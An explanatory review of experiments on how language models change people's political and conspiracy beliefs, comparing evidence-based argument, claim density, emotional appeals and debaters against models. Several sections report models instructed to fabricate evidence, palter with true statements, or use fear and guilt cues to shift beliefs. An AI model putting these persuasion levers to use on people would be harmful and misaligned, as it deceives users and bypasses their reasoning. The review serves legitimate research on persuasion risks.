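# Do manipulative tactics outperform honest, evidence-based persuasion by language models?

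## What counts as manipulation and how experiments measure persuasion

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs that learn from large collections of text and can converse on almost any subject. Since 2024, researchers have run experiments in which people talk with a model instructed to change their minds about a political issue, a conspiracy theory, or a decision about health or money. Much of this work bears on the old question of whether a speaker who is willing to mislead, frighten or shame people is more persuasive than one who gives only honest reasons.

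Of the tactics researchers have compared, arguing with facts and reasons changes attitudes most. This does not show that honest persuasion works better than manipulation, because the supposed facts may be false, or true but misleading, and listeners can seldom check them during a conversation.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and paltering

Researchers define "persuasion" differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses it only for changing minds with reasons that people can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it for any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist, which excludes force and threats. The broader definition fits the experiments better because a rating scale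 measures whether someone's answer changed, not whether the means were fair. Persuasion here therefore means any attempt to change a belief, attitude or action by communication.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of influence. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation misrepresents information or exploits biases and mental shortcuts, such as the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and does so in a way likely to damage the person's decision-making. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, builds on this distinction. It defines manipulation as deliberately getting around or weakening a person's capacity to reason, whereas rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's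 scrutiny. Both papers lead to a working definition of manipulation as influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning.

Both groups hold that manipulation does some harm as a process, whatever its outcome. Honest argument can also lead to a harmful outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who, for good reasons, persuades another person to feed a child a nutritious meal, when neither knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure process and outcome separately. They count manipulative cues in the model's replies, such as appeals to fear or guilt, to measure the process, and track changes in belief and behaviour to measure the outcome. The number of cues did not consistently predict the changes in belief and behaviour.

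Deception is trying to make someone believe something false, whether by false statements or by misleading true ones. It is one kind of manipulation, but a speaker can also manipulate someone by playing on their guilt, without planting any false belief. Lying is narrower than deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* quotes the dictionary definition, a false statement made with the intention to deceive, and adds that no definition is universally accepted. The word "intention" makes this definition especially hard to apply to language models, because philosophers dispute whether a model has intentions or beliefs at all. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, avoid the dispute by defining strategic deception in terms of behaviour. A system is strategically deceptive if it can produce true output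 when instructions or rewards favour it, and produces misleading output when they favour that instead. Errors that appear regardless of incentive do not count. Persuasion experiments are well suited to this test because the researchers write the instructions.

Paltering is the use of true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a recruiter who has read more than 100 applications, interviewed ten people and found only one, Claire, who can do the job. While negotiating her offer, he tells her that over 100 people applied and that he interviewed the ten strongest. Both statements are true, but they lead Claire to conclude that he has other good candidates. He would have lied if he had said he would happily hire any of three others, and he would have lied by omission if Claire had remarked that he must have plenty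 of choice and he had kept quiet. Rogers and colleagues found that people who palter think it more ethical than lying, while people who learn they were misled this way see little ethical difference between the two.

None of these boundaries is sharp. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while shaming the client's body. Jones and Bergen find no clear boundary when a speaker selects the facts that suit a case, as every advocate does. Appeals to emotion are not always manipulative either. El-Sayed and colleagues note that sound deliberation takes in relevant emotional information. Fear of a real danger, for example, can be a good reason to act.

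### Three properties of a message

Three properties of a message can vary independently: whether its claims are true, whether it appeals to evidence or to something else, and whether its conclusion is true. Treating "factual" as the same as "honest" and "emotional" as the same as "manipulative" confuses these properties.

In an invented example, a town's tap water is safe. Last year a laboratory tested 400 samples and found every one within the legal limits. In 2009 the regulator fined the waterworks for filing a form late. Twelve residents went to hospital with stomach complaints this spring, about as many as in any other spring.

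| Message | Claims | Appeal | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A laboratory tested 400 samples last year and all were within the limits. The water is safe." | True | Evidence | True |
| "A ten-year university trial in this town found no illness from the water. It is safe." (There was no trial.) | False | Evidence | True |
| "A government report found lead at nine times the limit. The water is poisoning people." (There was no report.) | False | Evidence | False |
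| "The regulator has fined the waterworks, and twelve people went to hospital this spring. The water is making us ill." | True, apart from the conclusion | Evidence, by paltering | False |
| "You have worried about this for months, and carried bottled water upstairs for your mother. You can stop. The water is safe." | True | Emotion | True |
| "What sort of parent gives a child that water?" | Nothing to check | Guilt | False, and only implied |

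The term "evidence-based argument" refers only to the third column of this table. It means argument that offers facts and reasons for its conclusion, though the supposed facts may be false. Rational persuasion, as El-Sayed and colleagues define it, is narrower because it requires trustworthy evidence. Under their definition, the invented university trial would count as manipulation even though the water really is safe. This matters for reading the results because researchers who instruct a model to argue with facts and evidence specify the kind of appeal but don't ensure that the claimed facts are true.

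Checking accuracy also misses some forms of manipulation. The paltering message would pass, and the guilt message contains no factual claims to score. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion. They suggest that the two may correspond only weakly, partly because models in their experiments appeared to palter.

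### What happens in an experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which followed a typical procedure with adults in the United Kingdom. The paper lists 76,977 participants, while Simon, writing in September 2026, gives more than 42,000. The lower figure is safer to quote.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with three statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their rating in a text box. The researchers then randomly assigned them to either a persuasive conversation with a model or a comparison group that had no such conversation. For each conversation, they also randomly selected the model and one of eight strategy instructions, such as telling stories, tying the issue to the listener's moral values,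 or presenting facts and evidence. The model argued for a position the researchers had set in advance. Conversations could run from two to ten turns and lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Afterwards, participants rated the same three statements again.

To fact-check the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract every claim specific enough to check against sources, and found 466,769 of them. Information density is the number of these claims in a conversation. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). Accuracy is either the average rating or the share of claims that count as true.

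Because one language model's grading of another may be unreliable, the researchers also had two professional fact-checkers rate 198 messages. Human and automatic accuracy ratings correlated strongly (0.84), but all the messages came from a single version of GPT-4o, so the result is weaker evidence that the grading works on other models.

Scoring details matter when comparing studies. Hackenburg and colleagues count a claim as accurate if it rates above 50, while Costello, Pelrine and colleagues count it as explicitly false only if it rates below 40. A claim rated 45 is therefore inaccurate in the first study but not explicitly false in the second. Hackenburg and colleagues also exclude conversations with no checkable claims when they compute the share of accurate claims, so a model that relied wholly on guilt would not affect that figure.

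The persuasive effect is the difference in average outcome between people who had the persuasive conversation and a comparison group who did not. Suppose 200 people rate their agreement with the statement "The city should close its centre to cars" from 0 to 100, and half of them then have the persuasive conversation. Both halves start at an average of 40. Afterwards, the persuaded half averages 52 and the comparison group averages 43, so the persuasive effect is 52 − 43 = 9 percentage points. The persuaded half's 12-point rise overstates the effect, because the comparison group rose 3 points without the conversation.

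Such drift can occur because writing down one's reasons prompts second thoughts. Regression to the mean can also cause it. People who give an extreme rating one time tend to give a milder one the next, because the first rating was partly due to chance. This can distort results when a study admits only people who believe something. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited believers in conspiracy theories and had a model argue against each person's theory. Belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points in a group that chatted with the model about firefighters, the American medical system or cats and dogs, so drift could explain only a small part of the change.

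An average also does not show how the change is distributed among participants. An average shift of nine points could mean that everyone moved by nine, or that one person in five moved by 45 and the rest did not move. Costello, Pennycook and Rand therefore also report that 23.1% of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side, compared with 1.5% in the comparison group.

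Studies use different comparison groups, which affects the effect sizes they report. In the Google DeepMind study, the comparison group read information cards that leaned towards one option, so the effect is what conversation adds to one-sided reading. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used no such group because earlier work had found almost no drift, and they report before-to-after changes. A 12-point change in one study and a 9-point effect in another may therefore come from equally persuasive models.

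### Four comparisons

Researchers have used this design to put four different questions.

Some experiments test which tactic works best for the same conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues compare eight instructions in this way. *Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, does so in its main experiment by changing one element of the debunking conversation at a time. In one condition, the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, though it still told people that their theory was false. Akbulut and colleagues likewise compare a model told to use manipulative cues with one that was not. Their milder condition is not quite an honest baseline, because the model was told not to deceive but still pursued a goal that it hid from the participant, and Akbulut and colleagues count transparent goals as part of rational persuasion.

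Another way to compare tactics is to keep the conclusion fixed and vary whether the model may lie. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues let the model invent evidence in some studies, and in another they added a truthfulness instruction, which told it to persuade only with accurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues instead told one model to use fabricated information.

Researchers can also vary whether the model argues for a true or a false conclusion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked people to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. Using only people who were unsure avoids comparing believers with sceptics, who differ in many other ways. In the researchers' own check, 91% of the theories were rated false, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

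Finally, researchers can sort finished conversations by accuracy score and check whether people changed their views more in the less accurate ones. This evidence is considerably weaker because the researchers did not assign how accurate each conversation would be. Suppose a participant who is curious and half-willing to change her mind asks for figures, and the model supplies a dozen, three of them wrong. Her conversation will look both inaccurate and persuasive, even if the errors did nothing to change her mind.

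Random assignment removes this problem. When chance decides who gets which version, the groups will on average be alike in curiosity, education, trust in AI and traits nobody measured, so a gap too large for chance must come from the version. Dropout can make the groups differ again. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 5.1% of participants dropped out of the debunking conversation, compared with 0.8% in a condition with a single message. Costello and colleagues reran the analysis, counting everyone who dropped out as not having changed their mind, and the effects held.

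Randomisation also supports causal claims only about what was randomly assigned. In the no-evidence condition of *Just the Facts*, the model offered fewer facts but also told many more stories, so the experiment compares two whole styles. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the model's instructions, not the number of claims it made. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to persuade more, which makes information density a likely explanation, but each instruction will have changed other things about the conversation too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested the truthfulness instruction on a separately recruited sample, so participants were not randomly assigned to either that instruction or the model that was free to lie. Some of the difference in results could in principle come from differences between the samples.

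An answer to one of the four questions does not settle the others. Even if claims presented as facts persuade better than stories, those claims may be made up. A model that argues equally well for true and false theories doesn't show that lies work as well as truths, because it can use true claims to support a false theory. Banning lies might severely weaken the argument for a flat Earth without weakening the argument for a round one. And where less accurate conversations persuade more, the reason may be that they contain many more claims, with the errors only a by-product.

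Testing whether dishonesty itself makes a model more persuasive requires comparing models that are allowed to lie with models that are forbidden to, ideally with random assignment and with both true and false conclusions. Even then, the ban usually covers only individual claims, so a model can obey it and still mislead people with true statements, which is called paltering.

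## How the number of factual claims drives attitude change

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the Levers study as three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. The figure of 76,977 participants is the total number of responses across all three, and many people took part more than once. Account numbers from Prolific, the online service the researchers used to recruit and pay participants, show 42,357 different people, which explains the lower figure that Simon gives. The repeats should not bias comparisons between tactics, because the researchers randomly assigned each person a tactic in every experiment.

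The 19 models ranged from Qwen1.5-0.5B, small enough to run on a laptop, to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, among the most advanced in May 2025. They argued for 707 positions on British politics, from housing and taxation to immigration and national security. Some positions came from topics in YouGov polls, and GPT-4o drafted others, half of them liberal and half conservative. With so many positions, a tactic was very unlikely to outperform the others just because it suited one subject.

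### Facts against other tactics

The eight instructions were these:

| Instruction | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible, with no strategy given |
| Information | Present many high-quality facts and pieces of evidence |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen before arguing |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative |
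| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agree |
| Moral reframing | Tie the position to the person's own moral values |
| Debate | Combine techniques from debates in the UK Parliament |
| Mega | Use any, all or none of the strategies above |

The information instruction worked best. It moved attitudes by 10.60 points relative to the comparison group, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic instruction, which gave the model no strategy. When Hackenburg and colleagues averaged the experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones, the advantage was 2.29 points (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75). The next-best instruction beat the basic one by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

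The choice of tactic matters less than one might infer from this ranking. A model told only to be persuasive achieves about four-fifths of the effect of the best instruction. Most of the persuasive effect therefore comes from what models do by default, and the eight instructions raise or lower it.

The ranking is still surprising given theories of politically motivated reasoning, which hold that people resist facts that threaten their group identity. These theories are why campaigners and researchers have put so much effort into stories, shared values and patient listening. Other political scientists have found that new information moves most people's attitudes in the direction it supports, whatever their starting views. The Levers results support this finding, at least for conversations with a model.

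A tactic that fails for a language model may still work for a person. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may see AI as less empathic, which would put deep canvassing and storytelling at a particular disadvantage. Deep canvassing may also have suffered because it uses part of the conversation for listening, and these conversations averaged only seven turns. Storytelling may have suffered because it calls for personal experiences, which a model doesn't have, so any first-person story it tells is invented. The "storytelling" tactic may therefore have involved more fabrication than its label implies, which is one reason not to read the ranking as a comparison of honest and dishonest tactics.

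Personalising the argument added little. The researchers tried three methods. In the simplest, the model was given the participant's starting rating and written explanation. In another, they trained models on conversations that included details such as age, education and party. In the third, a separate model used the same details to choose among possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. The estimate is precise enough to show that personalisation helps, but the information instruction helped about five times as much.

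### Counting the claims

The information instruction also produced the most fact-checkable claims. With it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. GPT-4o's counts of these claims seem reliable, since they correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more attitude change (interval 0.23 to 0.38). So an instruction that led models to make ten more claims than another would, on average, have moved attitudes about three points more.

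The strength of the relationship between the number of claims and persuasion is much less certain. The July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues reports a correlation of 0.76 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The version that *Science* accepted reports 0.77 (0.09 to 0.99). Both intervals range from almost no relationship to an almost perfect one.

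The intervals are this wide because the researchers compared only a small number of averages. Correlating claims with attitudes across more than 91,000 separate conversations would have let differences between participants distort the result, so they averaged all the conversations that shared an instruction. This left eight averages in each of four sets of conversations. Each average also contains sampling error, which tends to make a correlation look weaker than it is. The statistical model corrects for this, but with so few averages, the corrected estimate could still be much too high or too low.

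The slope of 0.30, which was calculated separately, measures how steeply attitude change rises with the number of claims, while the correlation measures how closely the averages follow that line. Together, the two figures are good evidence that instructions which produce more claims persuade more, but poor evidence of how much the other features of an instruction matter.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to answer that with a broader analysis of every combination of model, training method, instruction and personalisation. They used machine learning to predict how many claims each combination would produce, then tested how well this predicted number and people's starting attitudes together predicted their final attitudes. They compared the result with a lower limit, which left out the number of claims, and an upper limit, which used everything known about the combination to predict attitude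 change directly.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that starting attitudes alone explain 50.0% of the variation in final attitudes, and that adding everything known about the combination raises this to 52.5%. If adding only the predicted number of claims raises it to 51.1%, then that number accounts for 1.1 of the 2.5 added points, or 44%. The study's actual result was also 44%, and it was 75% when the researchers considered only models post-trained by their developers.

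These percentages apply only to differences between versions of the persuader, which explain only part of why one person changes her mind and another does not. They also include the effects of anything that tends to accompany claims. If a newer model both makes more claims and answers objections better, the percentage attributed to claims will include some of the benefit of its better answers.

Other results in the same study provide a check on the slope. The researchers gave some models a reward model, which chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least twelve candidates. Among openly available models, this added 2.32 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points, roughly a seventh of the gain. Either each claim counts for much more when a model makes few of them, or the reward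 model mostly selected for something other than the number of claims.

A second check supports the claim-count explanation better. The researchers selected the 500 conversations they would expect to be most persuasive, based on the model, training and instruction used. These moved attitudes by 15.9 points and contained 22.5 claims, compared with averages of 9.4 points and 5.6 claims. The 16.9 extra claims would predict a gain of about 5.1 points, most of the 6.5 observed.

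### Debaters against models

If making more factual claims persuades people more, a model should have a large advantage over a person, because it can write far more in the same conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by having models and people argue for the same ten British policy positions. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were newer than most of those in the Levers study, and all used the information instruction.

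Ordinary Prolific workers moved attitudes by 4.7 points relative to a comparison group that chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The researchers also held a four-round tournament among 1,154 workers and invited back roughly the top tenth, who moved attitudes by 7.2 points. The strongest human group, 56 competitive debaters including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points. The debaters chose the ten positions, received about eight hours' pay for research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models averaged 13.9 points across the first two experiments, and no individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect.

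The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to reply, while the models wrote 294 words and replied almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by changing the conditions for both the debaters and the models.

Forty-three human debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote somewhat longer messages and made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54%. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could have been chance.

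The researchers made some models write at the debaters' length and speed. Delaying messages was simple, but the models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length every day to correct for the messages already sent. For example, if the goal was 51 words and the models had averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample, the next target would be 45, since (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45. By the end, messages averaged 55 words.

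The limit reduced the models' advantage over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The average number of claims fell from about 37 to about 12.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds to reply | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect compared with unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 6.0 points lower |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | about 4.5 | 4.1 points lower |
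| Models with the limit | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 points lower |
| Models without the limit | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |

The claim counts for the debaters follow from the reported rise of 1.6 claims, or 54%, and are approximate.

Hackenburg and colleagues then plotted the average number of claims against the average persuasive effect for 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups (R² = 0.89). Once they took the number of claims into account, human and AI persuaders did not clearly differ in persuasive effect. The fit is close, but it is based on 13 averages, only four of them from groups of people. Groups that made more claims also differed in many other ways, such as how much and how fast they wrote.

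The researchers plotted claims on a logarithmic scale, on which going from five claims to ten counts as much as going from ten to twenty. This implies diminishing returns, and so does the experiment with the limit. There, the models made about 25 fewer claims and attitude change fell by 4.2 points. That is about 0.17 points per claim, little more than half the 0.30 found in the Levers study. The 0.30 figure is therefore best read as an average for conversations with relatively few claims, not as a rate that holds for any number of claims.

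### Is it the claims that persuade?

*How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the Levers study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, states in a heading that information density "drives" persuasion, but the text below says only that density "predicted" larger gains. "Predicted" is the safer word, because neither the Levers study nor the debater study randomly assigned the number of claims.

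The speed and length limit cut the number of claims by two-thirds, but it also shortened messages by four-fifths and added a wait of a minute and a half before each reply. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to evaluate claims and think of objections. If so, slowing the model down could make it less persuasive even if the number of claims stayed the same.

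When the limit applied, listeners' ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned also fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only six or seven points. This suggests that losing information mattered most, but the limit did more than remove facts.

Other analyses in the debater study make some rival explanations less likely. When the researchers considered claims and words together, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words, so length alone is probably not the explanation. A confident tone probably isn't either, because the models used fewer emphatic words than people did, and accounting for these words did not reduce the models' advantage. Longer conversations can't explain the result, because models took about as many turns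 with the limit as without it. Human persuaders who made more claims also tended to persuade more.

Some results are harder to explain by the number of claims. The models under the limit made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but were no more persuasive. The debaters therefore persuaded more per claim, perhaps because they chose their points more carefully or listened better. In 71% of conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were as persuasive as the fact-led ones. An information strategy may therefore outperform other tactics only for language models, even if making more claims helps everyone.

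A separate research group also failed to reproduce the benefit of the information instruction. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same instruction to four models and compared it with a plain request to persuade, in an experiment with 12,988 participants. The models argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, or against raising the US federal minimum wage.

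On immigration, the information instruction raised the share of people who supported the model's position by 19.6 points, and the plain request raised it by 21.0. On the minimum wage, the increases were 13.9 and 13.3 points, respectively. Three of the models did slightly better with the information instruction, but the differences could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 did worse, with an effect of 12.7 points, compared with 17.1 for the plain request. From this experiment and a later one with newer models, Chen and colleagues conclude that the instruction makes Claude and Grok models more persuasive and GPT models less persuasive.

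The claim-count explanation could still be right despite this result, because an instruction to use facts is only one way of getting more claims. If newer models already fill their replies with facts when told simply to persuade, the instruction would add few more. That could explain why three models gained almost nothing, but not why GPT-4.1 got worse. The developer can't fully explain the result either, since two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, benefited particularly from the same instruction in the Levers study. The result does show that telling a model to use facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

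Even if the number of claims does cause attitude change, it is not clear how. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations, but their data do not distinguish between them.

One explanation is that each claim makes the case a little stronger. A listener who hears that a policy saves money, has worked elsewhere and has wide support may reasonably shift their view further than someone who hears only one of these claims.

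Another possible explanation is that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to include one that matters to a particular listener. If each claim had a 5% chance of changing the listener's mind, the chance that at least one of 12 claims would succeed is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. With 37 claims, it is about 85%. Tripling the number of claims less than doubles the chance of success, which would fit the diminishing returns. But if people differed so much in which claims persuade them, personalisation should help a lot, and it helped very little in the Levers study. Perhaps people respond to much the same arguments, or perhaps a person's age, party and stated reasons are a poor guide to which argument will work.

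The last explanation is that people treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong argument. Someone who can't judge a dozen statistics about housing policy may still conclude that a position with so many statistics behind it is probably right.

Which of these explanations is correct affects whether persuasion by quantity counts as manipulation. Listeners are reasoning about evidence if they weigh each claim and find the case stronger, even if some of the claims are false. If the sheer number of claims impresses them instead, they are using a mental shortcut, and a persuader who piles up claims for that purpose is exploiting it, even if every claim is true. An instruction to present facts and evidence may therefore lead to the same text being honest argument for one listener and closer to manipulation for another.

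An experiment could separate these possibilities by holding the length and speed of messages constant and randomly varying how many distinct claims they contain. Adding true but irrelevant claims to some messages would test whether people treat the number of claims as a cue, because irrelevant claims should not persuade anyone who is weighing the evidence.

### How long the change lasts

Much of the effect fades within a month. In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. Of the original effect, 36% remained in one of the two sets of conversations they followed up and 42% in the other.

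The debater study covers a longer period. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy rated their attitudes. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The models were still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. The researchers preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. Listeners who had talked to a model were about as likely to return as those who had talked to a person.

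An effect that is still measurable after several months is unlikely to come only from participants telling researchers what they seem to want to hear. Psychologists have found that attitudes changed without much thought tend to fade faster, so if the models had outperformed human persuaders mainly by overwhelming listeners, the models' effect should have faded faster. Instead, about 14% of their effect remained, compared with 5% for people. This is only weak evidence against the idea that quantity works as a shortcut, because both remaining effects are small and uncertain, and human persuaders may have benefited from the same shortcut to a lesser degree.

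Because the effect decays, a single conversation produces much less lasting opinion change than the immediate results suggest. A campaign could talk to the same people repeatedly, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or increase it.

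## How far appeals without evidence change minds

A more direct test of whether facts persuade is to tell a model to argue without them and measure how much of its effect remains. In conversations about conspiracy theories and two national elections, this reduced the model's effect by about three-fifths to four-fifths. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead told a model to add fear, guilt and similar cues to its case. On political questions, this did not significantly increase the share of people who changed their minds.

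### Removing evidence from debunking conversations

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why. A model condensed each answer into one statement, for example that the US government faked the moon landing. Participants rated their confidence in their statement from 0 to 100, had three rounds of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4, and then rated the statement again. The first experiment tested eight versions of this procedure with 1,290 participants in total. The baseline version closely followed an earlier debunking study, and the others each changed one feature of it.

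| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing; the model argued against the theory with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| Inform only | The model had to describe the evidence, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The model had to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants expected to debate the AI | 11.9 |
| Open aim | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
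| General statement | The statement they rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| Early rating | Participants rated the theory before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the no-facts version did clearly worse than the baseline. After adjustment for starting belief, its effect on belief was 7.2 points smaller (95% interval 2.8 to 11.4), a reduction of about two-thirds. Of the people who began on the "true" side of the scale, 5.7% ended on the "false" side with the no-facts version, compared with 16.5% with the baseline.

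The two-thirds figure may be an underestimate, because this experiment had no comparison group to measure how much belief would have fallen anyway. If that fall was 1.4 points, as in the second experiment's comparison group, the model's effect was about 9.5 points with evidence and 2.4 without it, a loss of three-quarters. This correction is rough, because the two experiments used different participants and models. The gap is also wider when the analysis leaves out theories that may be partly true. Among the 906 people whose theory another language model labelled false or mostly false, belief fell by 13.4 points in the baseline version and 2.9 in the no-facts version.

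The inform-only version removed the attempt to persuade but kept the evidence. Belief fell just as far as in the baseline version, even though the model built much less rapport. However, participants still received an argument with a conclusion, because the model was prompted to explain why particular claims were true or false and what that implied about the theory as a whole.

These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so warmth, length or an apparently neutral AI could each add two or three points undetected. The results show only that a large effect doesn't depend on any of them.

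The concise version also provides some evidence against a simple rule that more claims persuade more. It halved the words and cut the claims per conversation from 26.2 to 17.7. At the Levers study's rate of 0.30 points per claim, 8.5 fewer claims should have reduced persuasion by about 2.6 points. The estimate was instead a gain of 2.7 points, with an interval from a loss of 1.5 to a gain of 6.9. The debater study's lower rate of 0.17 implies a loss of 1.4 points, which is just inside the interval. However, changes in policy attitudes and in conspiracy beliefs may not be comparable point for point.

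Costello and colleagues suggest that having the right counterevidence may matter more than having a lot of it. Someone who believes that the flag on the moon moved in the wind may only need to learn that it had a horizontal rod along the top. Ten more facts about the Apollo programme might add little. A single fact seldom settles a policy question, so the number of claims could matter more there.

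### What replaced the evidence

The no-facts prompt banned counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations and every other strategy based on reason. The model largely complied, making 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

The model still told participants that the theory was false, and some of them trusted AI. A person who thinks an AI system is well informed has some reason to take its opinion seriously, much as a patient may accept a doctor's judgement without reading the studies. Part of the 3.8-point fall may come from this verdict and part from drift, so stories and sympathy may account for less than the full 3.8 points.

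Data from ordinary debunking conversations make it plausible that people who trust AI more are easier for it to persuade. Across three experiments, the treatment effect was about 2.1 points larger for each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. But even people with fairly low trust changed their beliefs by 10.7 points, so deference cannot explain most of the change when the model does offer evidence.

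Instead of evidence, the model used analogies, stories and sympathy. In 91% of its first messages, it acknowledged the feelings behind the belief and asked participants to think about the people affected, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. In 19%, it raised the harm the theory might do. It told one believer in the Illuminati that running the world would be like organising a potluck dinner for thousands of guests, and the believer's rating fell from 85 to 65. It asked someone who blamed the US government for 9/11 to imagine the families' grief, and that person's rating stayed at 60.

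Some of these appeals did contain reasoning. The model asked another participant how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret, and then how a global group could keep one for centuries. That is an argument, even though it contains no checkable facts. If the model often made such arguments despite the ban, the experiment overstates how much appeals without reasons can change minds.

The no-facts version may also understate how well emotional appeals can work, because participants had just set out their evidence and the model could not answer it. Among those who explained their reaction, 24% complained that the model strayed off topic or engaged only superficially, compared with 4% in the other versions. Some of the loss in persuasion may therefore come from irritation at the model's evasion. A skilled emotional persuader might avoid this by choosing a listener who has not asked for evidence,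 or by answering briefly before turning to feelings.

The small amount of evidence here suggests that sympathy without facts works less well than other approaches on the people who care most about their conspiracy theory. Among the 33 people in the no-facts version who rated their theory very or extremely important to them, belief fell by 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero. Among the 320 such people in the other seven versions, it fell by 8.0 points. This is the opposite of what we might expect if conspiracy beliefs meet emotional or social needs, as many psychologists hold.

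Costello and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the model's first messages in four of the versions for their use of 16 strategies, which they combined into five broader ones. Belief tended to fall more when the model rebutted the person's claims with evidence, and when it cited sources and experts. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had almost no association with the change in belief. These correlations support the main experiment but are not a second causal test.

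### One message or a whole conversation

The second experiment in *Just the Facts*, with 903 participants and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the model needed a conversation to reduce belief. Belief fell by 11.8 points among participants who read a single message addressing the reasons they had given, compared with 14.6 points after a full conversation. After adjustment for the small fall in the comparison group, the single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%).

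In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation persuaded people more than a static message did. *Just the Facts* shows that a single message can have a large effect, but its results are also compatible with conversation adding a good deal. If a message has 79% of a conversation's effect, the conversation is about 27% more persuasive, and at the lower end of the interval it would be 72% more persuasive.

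The subject may also make a difference. Someone's case for a conspiracy theory often rests on a few factual points. The model already had those points when it wrote its message, but would have spent the first turns of a conversation finding them out. A tax or housing policy raises separate questions of cost, fairness and practicality, so each further turn lets the model raise a new one. Neither study tested this explanation.

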